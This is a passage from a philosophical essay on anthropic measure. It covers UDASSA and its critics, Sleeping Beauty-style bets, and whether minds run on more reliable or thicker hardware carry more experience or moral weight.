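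## Weighing minds by how easily they can be located

So far, every grade has applied to a system already picked out, such as a laptop, a wall or a bank of servers. UDASSA, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed on an internet mailing list in the late 1990s, also takes into account how hard the system is to pick out. It gives a mind less weight the longer a program has to be to produce that mind from nothing. Such a program will usually have to describe a whole universe, find the right brain or computer in it, and decode what it finds there.

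If you can't tell which of several observers you are, their weights are meant to determine how strongly you should expect to be each one.

### Drawing an experience at random

The name is short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution comes from a thought experiment about a universal computer, one that can run any program. We toss a fair coin to choose each bit of its input, and the computer reads a program from the front of the resulting string and runs it. The weight of a string *x* is the chance that the computer prints *x*:

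*m*(*x*) = Σ 2^−length(*q*),

where the sum covers every program *q* that prints *x*. The shortest programs dominate the sum, so *m*(*x*) is roughly 2^−*K*(*x*). Almond's measure for minds relied on the same coin tosses, but his programs were given a physical system to read. In UDASSA, the programs start with nothing.

The distribution *m* is "universal" because, for any distribution *P* that a computer can calculate, there is a positive constant *c*, the same for every *x*, such that *m*(*x*) ≥ *c* × *P*(*x*). Someone who uses *m* when *P* is correct will therefore never underestimate an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor. This makes *m* an attractive default for someone who knows nothing about where a string came from.

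The second half of the name concerns *observer-moments*, which are stretches of one observer's experience too short to contain a noticeable change. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* adapts Bostrom's principle that you should reason as if you were a randomly selected observer. In Finney's version, you reason as if your present observer-moment were randomly selected from all observer-moments. To apply *m*, we imagine scanning a brain and recording whatever matters for its experience as a string of bits in some standard format. The observer-moment's measure is the *m* of that string.

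Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, suggested making an observer's probability at an instant proportional to this weight. The computer scientist Paul Christiano later reached the same idea independently. Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, contrasts it with the usual approach, which first uses simplicity to choose a universe and then needs another rule to choose an observer inside it. UDASSA uses simplicity to choose both at once.

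The coin tosses do not have to actually happen. Finney took the distribution to be the basic fact about reality. On his view, universes, people and the number 3 all exist as patterns of information, some with more measure than others. Christiano started from the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists. But one can use *m* without accepting either view, treating it only as a starting point for estimating what one will observe.

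### A universe and an address

The most obvious program for printing an observer-moment contains all of its data. Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, guessed that such a program would be at least gigabytes long. He expected a program in two parts to be far shorter. The first part contains the laws of physics and the starting conditions, and simulates the universe. The second part finds the observer and translates the physical state into the standard format. If the parts take *n* and *r* bits, the program contributes 2^−(*n*+*r*) to the observer-moment's measure.

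Specifying where and when a brain exists takes surprisingly few bits. The visible universe has room for about 3 × 10^83 brains, so picking out one brain-sized region takes about 280 bits. Picking out one tenth of a second since the Big Bang takes about 60 more. Finney thought the whole second part might fit into 1,000 bits. That seems optimistic, because it also has to recognise nerve signals in raw physical data, at a scale where, he notes, one neuron would be the size of a galaxy. But even a million bits would be tiny compared with gigabytes.

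The translation step is the mapping from earlier sections, and the rest of the cost is new. To see the difference it makes, take the mind whose program is 10,000 bits long, and suppose that the universe takes 2,000 bits to describe. Here is the cost in bits of printing one late moment of that mind:

| Where the program finds the mind | Universe | Address | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
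| A laptop, using the voltage rule | 2,000 | 340 | 200 | 2,540 |
| A wall, using the clock rule | 2,000 | 340 | 10,000 | 12,340 |
| Nowhere: it just runs the mind's program | 0 | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |

The 20 bits in the last row specify which of a million steps to print. When only the mapping counted, the wall scored the same as an empty box. Here it scores much worse than having no wall, because a program that builds a universe, finds a wall in it and then does all the computation itself uses 2,320 unnecessary bits. This is a more satisfying way to treat joke interpretations than capping their penalty.

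A similar argument deals with a very short program that counts upwards from 1 and eventually prints the string for your present experience. A program that prints *only* that string would have to specify the number at which to stop, which is as long as the string itself.

A drawback of counting how easily a system can be located is that its measure no longer depends on the system alone. Two identical laptops running the same program have the same mapping, reliability and hardware, but one may still have more measure because it is easier to find.

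### Copies, giants and brains formed by chance

More copies of an observer-moment generally mean more programs that print it, so copying adds measure. A larger computer also has more measure, because it takes fewer bits to locate. One that fills eight times the volume takes three fewer bits, which gives it eight times the measure. A slower mind has more measure too, because each of its moments lasts longer and needs a less precise date. If engineers made a mind a million times smaller and a thousand times faster, each of its moments would take about 30 more bits to locate and have about a billionth of the measure. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, concluded that we should be surprised to find ourselves as minds like that, unless there were enough of them to make up for their lower measure.

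He also listed other predictions: there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today, and the universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for humans to exist. The last prediction is weaker than it sounds, because making the universe a million times bigger adds only 20 bits to an address, which slightly simpler laws could easily offset.

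UDASSA seems especially good at handling *Boltzmann brains*, which random physical processes very rarely produce. If those processes continue forever after the last stars burn out, such brains will vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and it is hard to say why you aren't one of them. The wait for such a brain grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it, so specifying the date it appears takes roughly 10^26 bits, while an ordinary brain's address takes 340 bits.

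But a reader pointed out in an online discussion in 2026 that a program can take a shortcut by finding your ordinary brain first and then searching the distant future for the first match. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, a chance-formed brain has about a millionth of your measure. That is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but far larger than 2^(−10^26).

One of Christiano's readers suspected that the theory wrongly predicts ten heads in a row more often than once in 1,024 attempts, because that pattern is simpler than one like HTTHTHHHTH. Christiano answered that the shortest program for your experience describes a lawful universe and then locates you in it, and that an instruction forcing these particular coins to land heads would make the program longer. He allowed that the theory might very slightly favour ten heads, but the same is true of any prediction method that uses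 the universal distribution.

Quantum mechanics is a more serious problem. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe keeps splitting into branches, so an address has to specify a branch as well as a place and time. Finney guessed that this could take about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) bits. Printing the observer-moment directly would take perhaps 10^10 bits. The shortest program would then contain no universe, and UDASSA would imply that the world around you probably doesn't exist.

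That estimate may be much too high. The address doesn't have to specify whether an atom decayed in a distant galaxy, because your experience is the same in both branches. Finney knew this, but still expected branches containing any particular moment to be far too rare. He considered giving up many-worlds instead, which would require apparently random quantum events to come from a short formula. Christiano hoped the descriptions pointing to each quantum outcome would match the probabilities physicists observe, and said he would tentatively reject his version of the multiverse if they didn't.

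### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano thought UDASSA also solved the puzzle of when a splitting computer becomes two minds. Bostrom had raised this puzzle by imagining insulation being slid into a computer's wires. In Christiano's example, a computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of you. It can split down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick, that keep running the same simulation.

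Bostrom concluded that the insulation creates the second mind. Christiano preferred to say that no step creates anything, because the total weight never changes. Suppose it takes 541 bits to describe the universe and point to one layer. The thick computer has two layers, so two 541-bit descriptions point to it, and together they weigh as much as one 540-bit description. After the split, each thin computer still takes 541 bits, so the total weight is the same.

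On this view, a simulation's weight depends on how much material runs it. Christiano accepted that this gives up substrate independence, at least for measure, since two computers can run the same program perfectly and still differ in weight. The view also has strange implications for anyone choosing which computer to live on.

### Rooms with short numbers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a long critique of UDASSA in 2021, centred on people who differ only in their address. Suppose you are one of a million identical people in identical white rooms, numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and you can't see your number. Most people would say you are equally likely to be in any of the rooms.

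Carlsmith assumes that the shortest program finds a person by giving the room number in binary. His computer reads three symbols: 0, 1 and a marker for the end of the program. Each symbol in a random input has a one in three chance of being right, so every extra digit divides the measure by 3. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four (1010), so the person in room 1 has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the measure of the person in room 10. Room 1,000,000 needs 20 digits, so the person there has less than a billionth of the measure of the person in room 1.

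He turns this into a bet. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other awakening, and each time you are offered a bet that wins $30 if you are in room 1 and loses $70 if you are in room 2. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so UDASSA makes room 1 three times as likely. The bet is then worth 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, and you should take it. But you will take it in both rooms, so you will always lose $40 overall. Carlsmith doesn't believe that he would walk out and find himself in room 1 three times out of four. If the rooms were numbered 0 and 1, the odds would be even, which makes it harder still to believe that the numbers are evidence of where you are.

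A defender can correctly answer that three-quarters of the measure does win the bet, but this only helps someone who already thinks measure is the right thing to count.

Uneven weights are useful when there may be infinitely many observers. *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* (1999), a message from Dai to Bostrom, points out that nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers, because equal probabilities could not add up to 1. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are a million numbered rooms or infinitely many, with one person in each. If everyone counts equally, the infinite world seems certain. With Carlsmith's penalty, all the people in rooms above 1,000,000 together add only about 0.03% to the total, so the two worlds remain almost equally likely.

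A milder penalty could keep this benefit, but if it treats the first trillion people almost equally, it also gives a theory that predicts a trillion people nearly a trillion times the support of a theory that predicts one. Many philosophers find it presumptuous to settle questions about cosmology this way, and avoiding this was one of the attractions of UDASSA.

Carlsmith admits that his room numbers are a caricature, and the real distribution might be less uneven. A program can also give every room a code of the same length, and twenty binary digits are enough for a million rooms. Fewer than one room in eight can have a code more than three digits shorter than that, so most people would be within a factor of eight of one another. A few people in easily described rooms would still have vastly more measure than the rest, and Christiano accepted that an observer near a very simple landmark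 would have this advantage.

### Which program is the shortest?

Carlsmith's deeper objection is that nobody knows how the shortest program would find you, so nobody knows what UDASSA implies. The programs don't need a separate part for the address. A program might save space by reusing the code for the laws of physics as coordinates. According to Carlsmith, Christiano said in conversation that he doesn't straightforwardly endorse the division into a universe and an address.

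Even if we accept the division, a program could find a computer in many ways. One program might choose an atom at random and decode whatever surrounds it. Another, which a reader suggested to Christiano, might find the computer early in its history and follow it from then on. A third might choose at random from a long list of all the separate computers in the universe. The table gives the total measure of Christiano's simulation under each method, taking its starting measure as 1.

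| What happens to the thick computer | Choose an atom | Follow the computer | Choose from a list of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It splits into two thin ones | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It loses one of its layers | ½ | 1 | 1 |

Christiano's conclusion about splitting holds for the first two methods but not the third. His conclusion that thickness matters holds only for the first. He gave no argument that choosing an atom is the shortest method, and Carlsmith sees no reason to assume it. The result in the two-layer case depends on a guess about which method would be shortest, so the case can't be evidence for UDASSA.

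The same uncertainty affects the best-known puzzle in this area, *Sleeping Beauty*. Experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake Beauty on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how likely is heads? Issa Rice's notes, *UDASSA*, give two answers. If the programs that locate the three possible awakenings are equally long, the answer is 1/3. But a program might use one bit for the coin and then, only after tails, another bit for the day. Heads then has a weight of 1/2, each tails awakening has 1/4, and the answer is 1/2. Rice couldn't tell which is right.

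In a deliberately silly example from Carlsmith, a coin toss determines how many people there are. If it lands heads, there are ten people in a row of rooms with prime numbers on the doors, hats of increasing size and a few singing pigeons. If it lands tails, there are ninety people in similar rooms. The main rival theories immediately give the chance of heads as 1/10 or 1/2. To get an answer from UDASSA, we would have to know whether the shortest program locates people by the prime numbers, the hats or the pigeons.

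He also wonders why he isn't a quark. A program written in the language of physics could easily print some data about a particle, whereas finding an observer seems to require the concept of an observer, which may take many bits. *Summary of UDASSA* deals with a similar worry by considering only patterns about as complex as we are. Rival theories also assume that you are an observer, but Finney hoped the universal distribution would explain what we experience without such extra rules.

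Some defenders respond by averaging over their ignorance. If we can't tell which of ten people has the shortest address, we can treat them as equally likely, and the bets on room numbers no longer look attractive. Carlsmith agrees that this works for people in the same world. It doesn't help with heads against tails, where there is no obvious neutral answer, and it means the answer no longer comes from the universal distribution.

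Another defence appeals to the guarantee that made the distribution universal. LessWrong's *UDASSA* page notes that UDASSA can differ from any other rule for choosing an observer only by a factor that depends on how complicated the other rule is. If the correct rule takes 30 bits to state, UDASSA will underrate that rule's predictions by at most a factor of about a billion, and someone who keeps learning from experience can eventually correct for that. But we can't repeat most of these experiments, and a factor of a billion is more than enough to reverse every verdict about rooms, layers and coins.

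### Why Dai gave it up

Dai had abandoned UDASSA years before Carlsmith's critique. His *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007) imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer you will never escape. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die and will support your family if you correctly guess whether it landed on 0. If it landed on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer, and all 91 of you give the same reply.

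If you count each copy equally, you should be 91% confident that the die shows 0, because 91 of every 100 copies of you are in that situation. Yet if you answer "not 0", your family gets the money nine times out of ten. Dai would give that answer, and he concluded that choices should depend on the measure of the outcomes you care about rather than the measure of your own observer-moment.

Finney replied by supposing that the copies live separately for a few days, until they are 91 different people. You would then very naturally think you were probably one of them, but you would still answer "not 0" for your family's sake. So the case doesn't show that the 91% is wrong. Dai accepted this, but asked why anyone should calculate a probability and then ignore it. Another participant, Stathis Papaioannou, observed that the conflict arises because the scientist copies you and not your family, and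 that a reward for yourself would change the problem.

Even the 91% figure depends on how a program finds the copies. When Dai reposted the argument in 2019, as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, a reader objected that a program needs extra bits to specify which copy you are. Choosing among 91 copies takes about 6.5 bits, which divides the measure of each by 91. The copies together would then have no more measure than one person, and the probability of 0 would return to 10%.

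Dai's other reasons concern the universal distribution itself. Like K, it depends on the choice of a universal computer, and he couldn't see what would make any one computer the right choice. Finney shared this worry, since one computer might make heads more likely and another tails. He hoped that someone would find an obviously basic machine, though Müller's proof later ruled out one way of finding it.

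Dai also came to think that computation is too small a part of mathematics. In *is induction unformalizable?*, aliens offer to sell us boxes that solve the halting problem, which means they can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every program. Our scientists test a free sample and find no fault, but the AI that protects Earth from fraud forbids the sale. The AI uses UDASSA, which gives zero probability to a universe containing such a box, and no number of successful tests could raise that probability. Dai tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, which cover far more of mathematics, but he then had to choose a set theory, and this approach still ruled out some conceivable devices.

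When Christiano revived the idea in 2011, Dai added a problem about what you should expect to happen to you. Suppose somebody copies you today and then copies the copy tomorrow, so there are three of you. Should you expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2, because the first copying gave you an even chance, or 1/3, because there are three people at the end? UDASSA gives each of the three a measure but doesn't connect any of them to the person you are now.

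Dai came to treat measure as an expression of how much a person cares about different outcomes, which removes the need to find one correct universal computer. Schmied (2026), in *PSA*, describes the debate since then as a choice between this view and an objective measure, and finds both unsatisfying. The objective measure favours people who are easy to locate, and it seems odd for probabilities to depend entirely on what we care about.

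Schmied's alternative is to use no measure and add up every occurrence of an experience, even if there are infinitely many. No mind would then count for less because it takes a long description to locate. This would require a kind of number for which infinity plus one is more than infinity, such as the hyperreal numbers that the philosopher Toby Ord has recently used to compare infinite totals. But such infinite sums can depend on the order of their terms, and there is no natural order for all possible experiences. Schmied suggests that a universal computer might supply one, which could bring back the preference for simple descriptions, along with some of its problems. Boltzmann brains would also be a problem again, since each would count as much as an ordinary brain.

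## Arguments that valuable minds should be highly implemented

Suppose two systems realise the same good life, with the same thoughts and feelings, but one implements that life more fully. Some people think the fuller implementation is better. If they are right, anyone who builds machines that run minds should raise the degree of implementation for every mind whose life is worth living, even though this won't make the life any happier, longer or more interesting.

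Almond comes closest to stating the claim outright. Tomasik quotes him in *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* as saying that "the greater the degree of redundancy in the substrate, the greater the value" we should assign to it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest only that robust implementation may be one of the quantities of experience, and a builder would need an argument before spending money on it.

### From a second copy to a better machine

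One argument extends what people already think about copies:

1. Two separate, identical good lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. The second life adds value only by adding more experience, since it contains nothing new.
3. The quantity of experience also increases when a machine implements a life to a higher degree.
4. Therefore, a higher degree of implementation makes a good life more valuable.

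Bostrom's examples of unreliable and partly split computers support the third premise. On the first premise, Kent (2017) asks in *Replication Ethics* whether, if a technology let the same conscious life happen N times, that would be worth about N times as much as the life happening once, or about the same. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively say that two independent runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. For the argument to work, value must also increase in proportion to experience.

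Bostrom's ethical case for counting both copies used a brain in severe pain. The premise is easier to accept there, because a second agony seems as bad as the first, however similar they are, while a second, identical happy life may seem a poor use of a computer that could have run a different one. Someone could consistently hold that repeated suffering adds up in full but repeated happiness doesn't. The argument that valuable minds should be highly implemented would then fail for happy lives, which are the ones it is meant to cover.

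Unification contradicts the first premise, because it holds that a second copy adds no experience. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter regarded two synchronised copies of a tortured mind as one individual in two places, and thought the second copy made things worse only because the two might diverge. Someone who accepts Unification could still want to raise the degree to which a system implements a life, if nothing else implements that life. But in an infinite universe some other system already implements it fully, so raising the degree would add nothing.

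Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, rejects functionalism because he thinks it miscounts minds. He argues that standard functionalism implies that duplicating a person molecule by molecule would result in three persons, or perhaps only one, instead of two. One way to get a third person is to treat each neuron and its duplicate as a single component with a spare, so that the two brains together form another brain. Bostrom can answer this version of the argument because he counts minds by how independently they can operate, and the combined brain can't operate independently of the other two.

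The step from copies to degrees also has a gap. A gradual series of machines suggests that value doesn't jump at any point, but value could still rise steeply among very unreliable machines and level off among reliable ones. If it is merely indeterminate whether the machines in the middle have the experience, a builder has a reason to make a machine reliable enough that it is well outside the borderline cases, but no reason to make it more reliable than that.

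Ordinary computers are already almost perfectly reliable. Suppose a gate makes one error in 10^15 operations. It scores within 2 × 10^−15 of the maximum on a scale where coin-tossing scores 0 and perfect reliability scores 1. Making every gate perfect would therefore add about two quadrillionths of a life, while running the mind on a second computer would add a whole life.

### Twice the size or twice the probability

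In the forum thread *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, someone asks whether you should pay more for two identical 100-year simulations of yourself than for one. A commenter replies that adding the second simulation intuitively seems no different from one ordinary run, and that the same is true of doubling the size of the transistors or running a single simulation at half speed for 200 years.

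The same commenter makes an exception for quantum mechanics. A simulation with twice the quantum amplitude would be four times better, because an outcome's probability is proportional to the square of its amplitude. But the person in the simulation would not notice the difference, just as they would not notice bigger transistors.

Nearly everyone agrees that doubling the probability of a good future doubles its expected value. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome with any probability happens, and a more probable future is one that has more measure. Someone who accepts this interpretation and still cares about probabilities therefore already values having more of the same life, even though that life feels no different. This is a difficulty for anyone who dismisses degrees of implementation because they make no felt difference.

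It doesn't follow that they should also value thicker transistors. Quantum measure takes over the role that probability had in our decisions before anyone thought of many worlds, but transistor thickness had no such role. And someone who rejects many-worlds can say that a 50% chance of a life is a chance of a whole life rather than a guarantee of half a life.

### Keeping walls out of the sum

Another argument starts from the codebooks that find minds in walls:

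1. For every possible mind, some contrived mapping finds it in any wall, and each of these minds is real.
2. If all these minds counted equally, nothing anyone built would make a difference to the total.
3. What people build does make a difference.
4. Therefore, minds that only a contrived mapping can find must count for less, and a good life is worth more in a system that implements it to a higher degree.

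The second premise follows from simple counting. Suppose a laptop running a happy mind and a wall go through the same number of distinct states. For any sequence of mental states of that length, exactly one assignment of mental states to the wall's states produces it, and the same is true of the laptop. If every mapping counts equally, the two contain the same collection of minds. Replacing the happy program with a miserable one would not change the laptop's collection either.

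A similar argument came up in another online discussion, where someone asked who decides whether the light grains on a beach stand for 0 and the dark ones for 1. Another participant answered that the material a mind runs on shouldn't affect its moral status, so every computable mapping should count. But we need a finite total to compare worlds. The number of possible mappings grows exponentially with their length, so their weights have to shrink exponentially with length.

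The person who had raised the question then asked why anyone should care less about a mind in the sand because it is hard to specify, if it feels just as much pain as any other. Wanting a finite sum is a good reason to look for weights, but it isn't evidence that the mind in the sand suffers less. The reply was that these weights generalise the number of copies, so a mind with a low weight is like a mind with few copies. This relies on the step from copies to degrees, so the argument about walls isn't enough without that step.

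This objection is less of a problem for Tomasik, who is deciding how much to care, than for Finney, who wanted to know which minds exist. Avoiding absurd totals is a good reason to choose one way of caring over another, but an answer about which minds exist may be true even if it is inconvenient. Bishop would say the absurdity counts against computationalism itself.

### A threshold instead of a scale

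The argument also assumes that only a low weight can keep walls out of the sum. On a *threshold view*, a system must pass a test to implement a mind at all, and every system that passes counts fully. Chalmers's and Mallah's conditions are tests of this kind, and so is the rule that the mapping must be shorter than the program, which Silas Barta defended against Almond in the comments on steven0461's post. If a wall fails the test, it implements no minds, so no weights are needed to exclude it.

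A threshold view gives a builder no reason to improve a machine that already meets the threshold. The view fits well with Bostrom and Shulman's proposed principle against discriminating by substrate, on which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on. The principle doesn't rule out a scale, since one being could have a larger quantity of the same experience. But people who find the principle attractive may be uneasy about giving a person more weight for running on better hardware.

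A defender can answer Almond's complaint about arbitrary cut-offs by making the cut-off gradual. Suppose systems that save less than a tenth of the program's length get a weight of 0, those that save more than half get a weight of 1, and the weight rises smoothly in between. A single bit then makes little difference to the weight, the wall still scores 0, and every ordinary computer scores 1.

Excluding walls therefore doesn't show that one good computer is better than another. To show that, the argument needs a scale that keeps rising among serious candidates for implementing a mind, and excluding walls doesn't require such a scale.

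### Which version of yourself to expect

The remaining argument appeals to self-interest:

1. Several machines run versions of you, and you can't tell from the inside which version you are.
2. You should expect to be each version in proportion to its measure.
3. A machine that implements a version to a higher degree gives it more measure.
4. Therefore, you should want the versions with good lives to be highly implemented.

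If he could be in either of two situations, one with a thousand times the measure of the other, Almond would expect to be in the high-measure one, at odds of 1,000 to 1. He also imagines a billion computers running the same simulation of you, in which you are about to see a red ball, and one computer running a simulation in which you are about to see a blue ball. If you don't know which simulation you are in, he thinks you should expect to see red.

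The commenter loqi replied that a mind has no location. All the simulations contain the same experiences until the box opens, so loqi identified with all of them and expected to see both colours, which would leave no single ball for the odds to refer to.

Others would say that copies don't count, which makes the odds 50/50. Almond objected that no two machines are exactly alike. One might represent a binary digit by 11.964 volts and another by 11.985. If tiny differences make the programs distinct, the odds of red jump from even to a billion to one. Someone who ignores copies can answer that only differences in experience matter, and that a few hundredths of a volt don't change experience. This is reasonable, but it requires a rule for which physical differences to ignore, and the same problem arose in choosing a mapping.

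Counting machines equally is also difficult, because it isn't always clear how many machines there are. *Weighting the probability of being a mind* describes two computers, each running a mind, one of which is shown a red light and the other a green light. The chance of seeing red seems to be 1/2, and adding a second red computer seems to raise it to 2/3. The post argues that this way of counting leads to paradoxes and proposes weighting each mind by the amount of matter in its computer. Christiano reached a similar conclusion from his example of a computer two atoms thick.

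### A bet against thick computers

*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* argues against this with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. It involves computers printed on flat sheets. We can stick two of these computers together, face to face, to make one thick computer, and peel them apart again later. The post compares two experiments that each begin with a fair coin toss.

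In one thought experiment, one thin computer runs a certain person if a fair coin lands heads, and two do if it lands tails. Suppose the person on each computer can take a bet that wins $10 on tails and loses $15 on heads. Tails pays out twice, so the average gain is half of $20 minus half of $15, or $2.50. The person should bet as if the probability of tails were 2/3.

In the other experiment, tails produces one double-thick computer. It can take only one bet, so the average result is half of $10 minus half of $15, a loss of $2.50. Anyone who let thickness raise the probability of tails to 2/3 would take this bet. The losses grow with thickness. A tenfold thickness would raise the probability of tails to 10/11, which makes it seem worth risking $90 to win $10, but that bet loses $40 on average.

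Almond can say that the experience of winning has more measure when the thick computer has it. As with Carlsmith's numbered rooms, this is true on Almond's theory but won't persuade anyone who doesn't already count by measure. The bets at least show that thickness isn't a useful guide for someone who wants to end up with more money.

The post also suggests knocking on the side of the thick computer and asking how many meals to order. Two people would want two meals, but the thick computer runs the same program as a thin one, so it orders only one. This test is weaker because the number of orders depends on how the machine communicates with the outside world, which may not match the number of experiences inside it. Suppose insulation fully separates the two halves, and both are connected to one printer that prints their matching orders on top of each other. We would still receive an order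 for one meal, but Bostrom would count two minds.

A program could measure its own thickness with instruments and give its desires more weight when it was thicker. The post points out that somebody could just as easily write a program that gives its desires more weight at high tide, and nobody would conclude that high tides increase experience.

### What the mind inside would notice

Many people reject all three arguments because they think a higher degree of implementation makes no difference to the mind itself. Tomasik (2013) turned this thought into a principle, the *criterion of subjective indistinguishability*, under which two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell from the inside which one you are. For example, if doctors made an atom-for-atom copy of your body while you slept, and both bodies woke up on identical tables, you couldn't tell whether you were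 the original or the copy.

By this criterion, an improvement that leaves your thoughts unchanged doesn't give you any more moral weight. You couldn't tell whether your memories were in neurons, on a disk or on sheets of paper, provided your brain could read the paper fast enough. If your brain were electronic, you also couldn't tell whether its wires had doubled in thickness, so thicker wires wouldn't give you more moral weight.

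Almond agrees that the mind notices nothing. He replies that measure matters because it affects how likely you are to find yourself in a situation, even though it doesn't change what the situation is like.

A second copy makes no felt difference either, yet it adds experience if Duplication is true. So if we conclude that a change has no value because it is unnoticeable, we must conclude the same about copies. Under the criterion, we weigh two versions of a brain equally once we have identified them, but we can't use it to determine how many versions a machine contains, or whether a machine can contain 0.85 of one.

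Tomasik also noticed that we can't ask whether "you" can tell which brain you are without assuming how many of you there are, and it isn't clear whether Bostrom's insulation leaves one of you or two. In 2016 he added that it is unclear what counts as telling two minds apart. If it means saying which one you are, a person with severe aphasia, who can't produce speech, would fail, and if it means pressing a button, so would someone who can't move.

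He suggested a revised criterion that gives equal weight to every version of your brain that some system *saliently* instantiates. He admitted that this leaves open what counts as an instantiation, since a crude model of your general behaviour might or might not qualify. Salience also seems to be a matter of degree. The revised criterion could be a threshold view, on which every sufficiently salient version counts equally, but it would then need a cut-off for salience, even though the principle had seemed to make degrees irrelevant.

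### Thicker wires or a second machine?

What a builder should do depends heavily on which scale is right. The table shows how much of a good life each purchase would provide, where 1 is the amount provided by one ordinary, reliable computer. It assumes that no other system implements the same life.

| Purchase | Reliability scale | Weight by material | Threshold view | Unification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
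| One computer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One computer with everything twice as thick | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One computer with three gates for every job | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two separate computers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Thicker wires are better for their own sake only if we weight minds by the amount of material that implements them. One argument for this weighting uses Bostrom's thought experiment in which insulation is slid into a computer, dividing it into two halves. If adding the insulation creates no value, each half is worth half as much as the whole, so a computer with twice the material is worth twice as much. Bostrom avoids this conclusion by insisting that the insulation creates a second mind. Tomasik leans towards Bostrom's view and thinks the size of the wires matters little, if at all.

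Two of Tomasik's comparisons suggest opposite conclusions. Cutting a large painting into four pieces surely doesn't make it four times as valuable, which suggests that splitting a mind creates nothing. But if a mad scientist moved half your brain into another body and both halves learned to live normally, most people would think the two resulting people deserved more concern than you did alone. Neither case is very close to the insulated computer, because the pieces of the painting show different things and the two people go on to lead different lives, whereas the two halves of the computer go through exactly the same states.

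Redundancy and reliable parts are easier to justify, because a life's degree of implementation matters only if the life happens. In the earlier example, gates are right 99% of the time and a program has 1,000 operations. Three separate computers built from single gates would each provide 0.98 of a mind on a flawless run, but each has a flawless run only about once in 23,000 attempts, so together they provide about 0.0001 of a mind on average. If one computer uses the same gates in trios that vote, and the votes never fail, it has a flawless run about 74% of the time and provides about 0.74 of a mind on average. Engineers would recommend the trios even without a theory of quantity.

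A second computer also provides insurance, as another commenter in the thread about uploads pointed out. Suppose each computer has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed before it starts. Someone who thinks duplicates add nothing would still buy a second computer to raise the chance that at least one survives from 90% to 99%. For someone who values both copies fully, the second computer raises the expected number of lives from 0.9 to 1.8. It is therefore worth 0.09 of a life to the first person and 0.9 to the second, so both might buy it at a low price but only the second at a higher one.

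Is it better to have one machine that implements a mind to a given degree, or two that each implement it half as much? On Bostrom's scale a single computer can't exceed 1, so the choice might be between one machine at 0.8 and two at 0.4. If only the total quantity matters, these are equally good. If machines below 0.5 have no experience at all, the machine at 0.8 is far better. It is also the safer choice if fractions only reflect vagueness, since a precise standard might exclude both weaker machines. But two machines are better protected against accidents, and they could later run different lives.

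The copper in the thicker wires could instead go into a computer for somebody new, or into faster hardware for the existing mind. Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of the computation, so doubling the speed would fit 200 years of life into a century. A builder who weighted lives only by material would value the thicker wires as much as the new person if both used the same amount. Most people would prefer the new person or the longer life, even if they thought the thicker wires added some value.

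### When the mind is suffering

All of this advice reverses for a life that is worse than nothing. If more experience of a good life is better, then more experience of a bad one is worse, so whoever runs such a mind should implement it to as low a degree as possible. In Bostrom's example, the quantity of pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 without the pain feeling any different, which would then count as a 70% improvement.

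Using unreliable parts would be a bad way to reduce the quantity of pain without changing its character. It works only on the rare runs in which every part happens to give the right output. On nearly all other runs, the program goes wrong, and there is no guarantee that what it does instead will hurt less. Thinner wires would avoid this problem, but they help only if weighting by material is correct.

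The sufferer would also have no reason to be grateful for a lower degree of implementation, since they would report and remember the same pain and beg just as hard for it to stop. A company could announce that it had cut the suffering of its digital workers by 70% without changing anything the workers could detect. Because the theory is so uncertain, lowering the degree should at most supplement measures that work under any theory, such as stopping the program or removing the cause of the pain.

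This uncertainty also affects lives that builders expect to be good. Raising the degree multiplies everything good and bad in a life by the same factor. A builder who doubled it without being able to predict how the life would go would double the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. People who prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness have a further reason not to raise the degree, because most good lives contain some pain.

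### Less conscious, or less experience?

Philosophers separately debate whether consciousness comes in degrees. The usual examples are people under anaesthesia, infants and simpler animals. Andrew Lee has defended the idea against critics who think it is confused, and argues that most theories of consciousness imply it.

Bostrom warns against using these examples to support fractional minds. As someone drifts into dreamless sleep, their awareness breaks into fragments that become briefer, rarer and more diffuse, so the character of the experience changes. The quantity of each experience might also fall, but the example doesn't show that it does. His thought experiments with computers are artificial because he wanted to keep the character fixed and vary only the quantity.

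The size of an experience is different from its quantity in Bostrom's sense. *Experience size* defines an experience as everything one subject feels at once, which for a person typically includes a field of vision, sensations of pressure across the body and an inner monologue. A mind with a wider field of vision could have a larger experience. It would notice if half the field disappeared, whereas a mind whose quantity of experience fell from 1 unit to 0.5 would still see the whole field.

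Someone could agree with Lee that a sleepy person is less conscious than an alert one and still deny that a lucky run on bad hardware contains less experience than a normal run. Someone could also hold the reverse, because Bostrom's view allows consciousness to be all or nothing for any given system, with only its amount varying.

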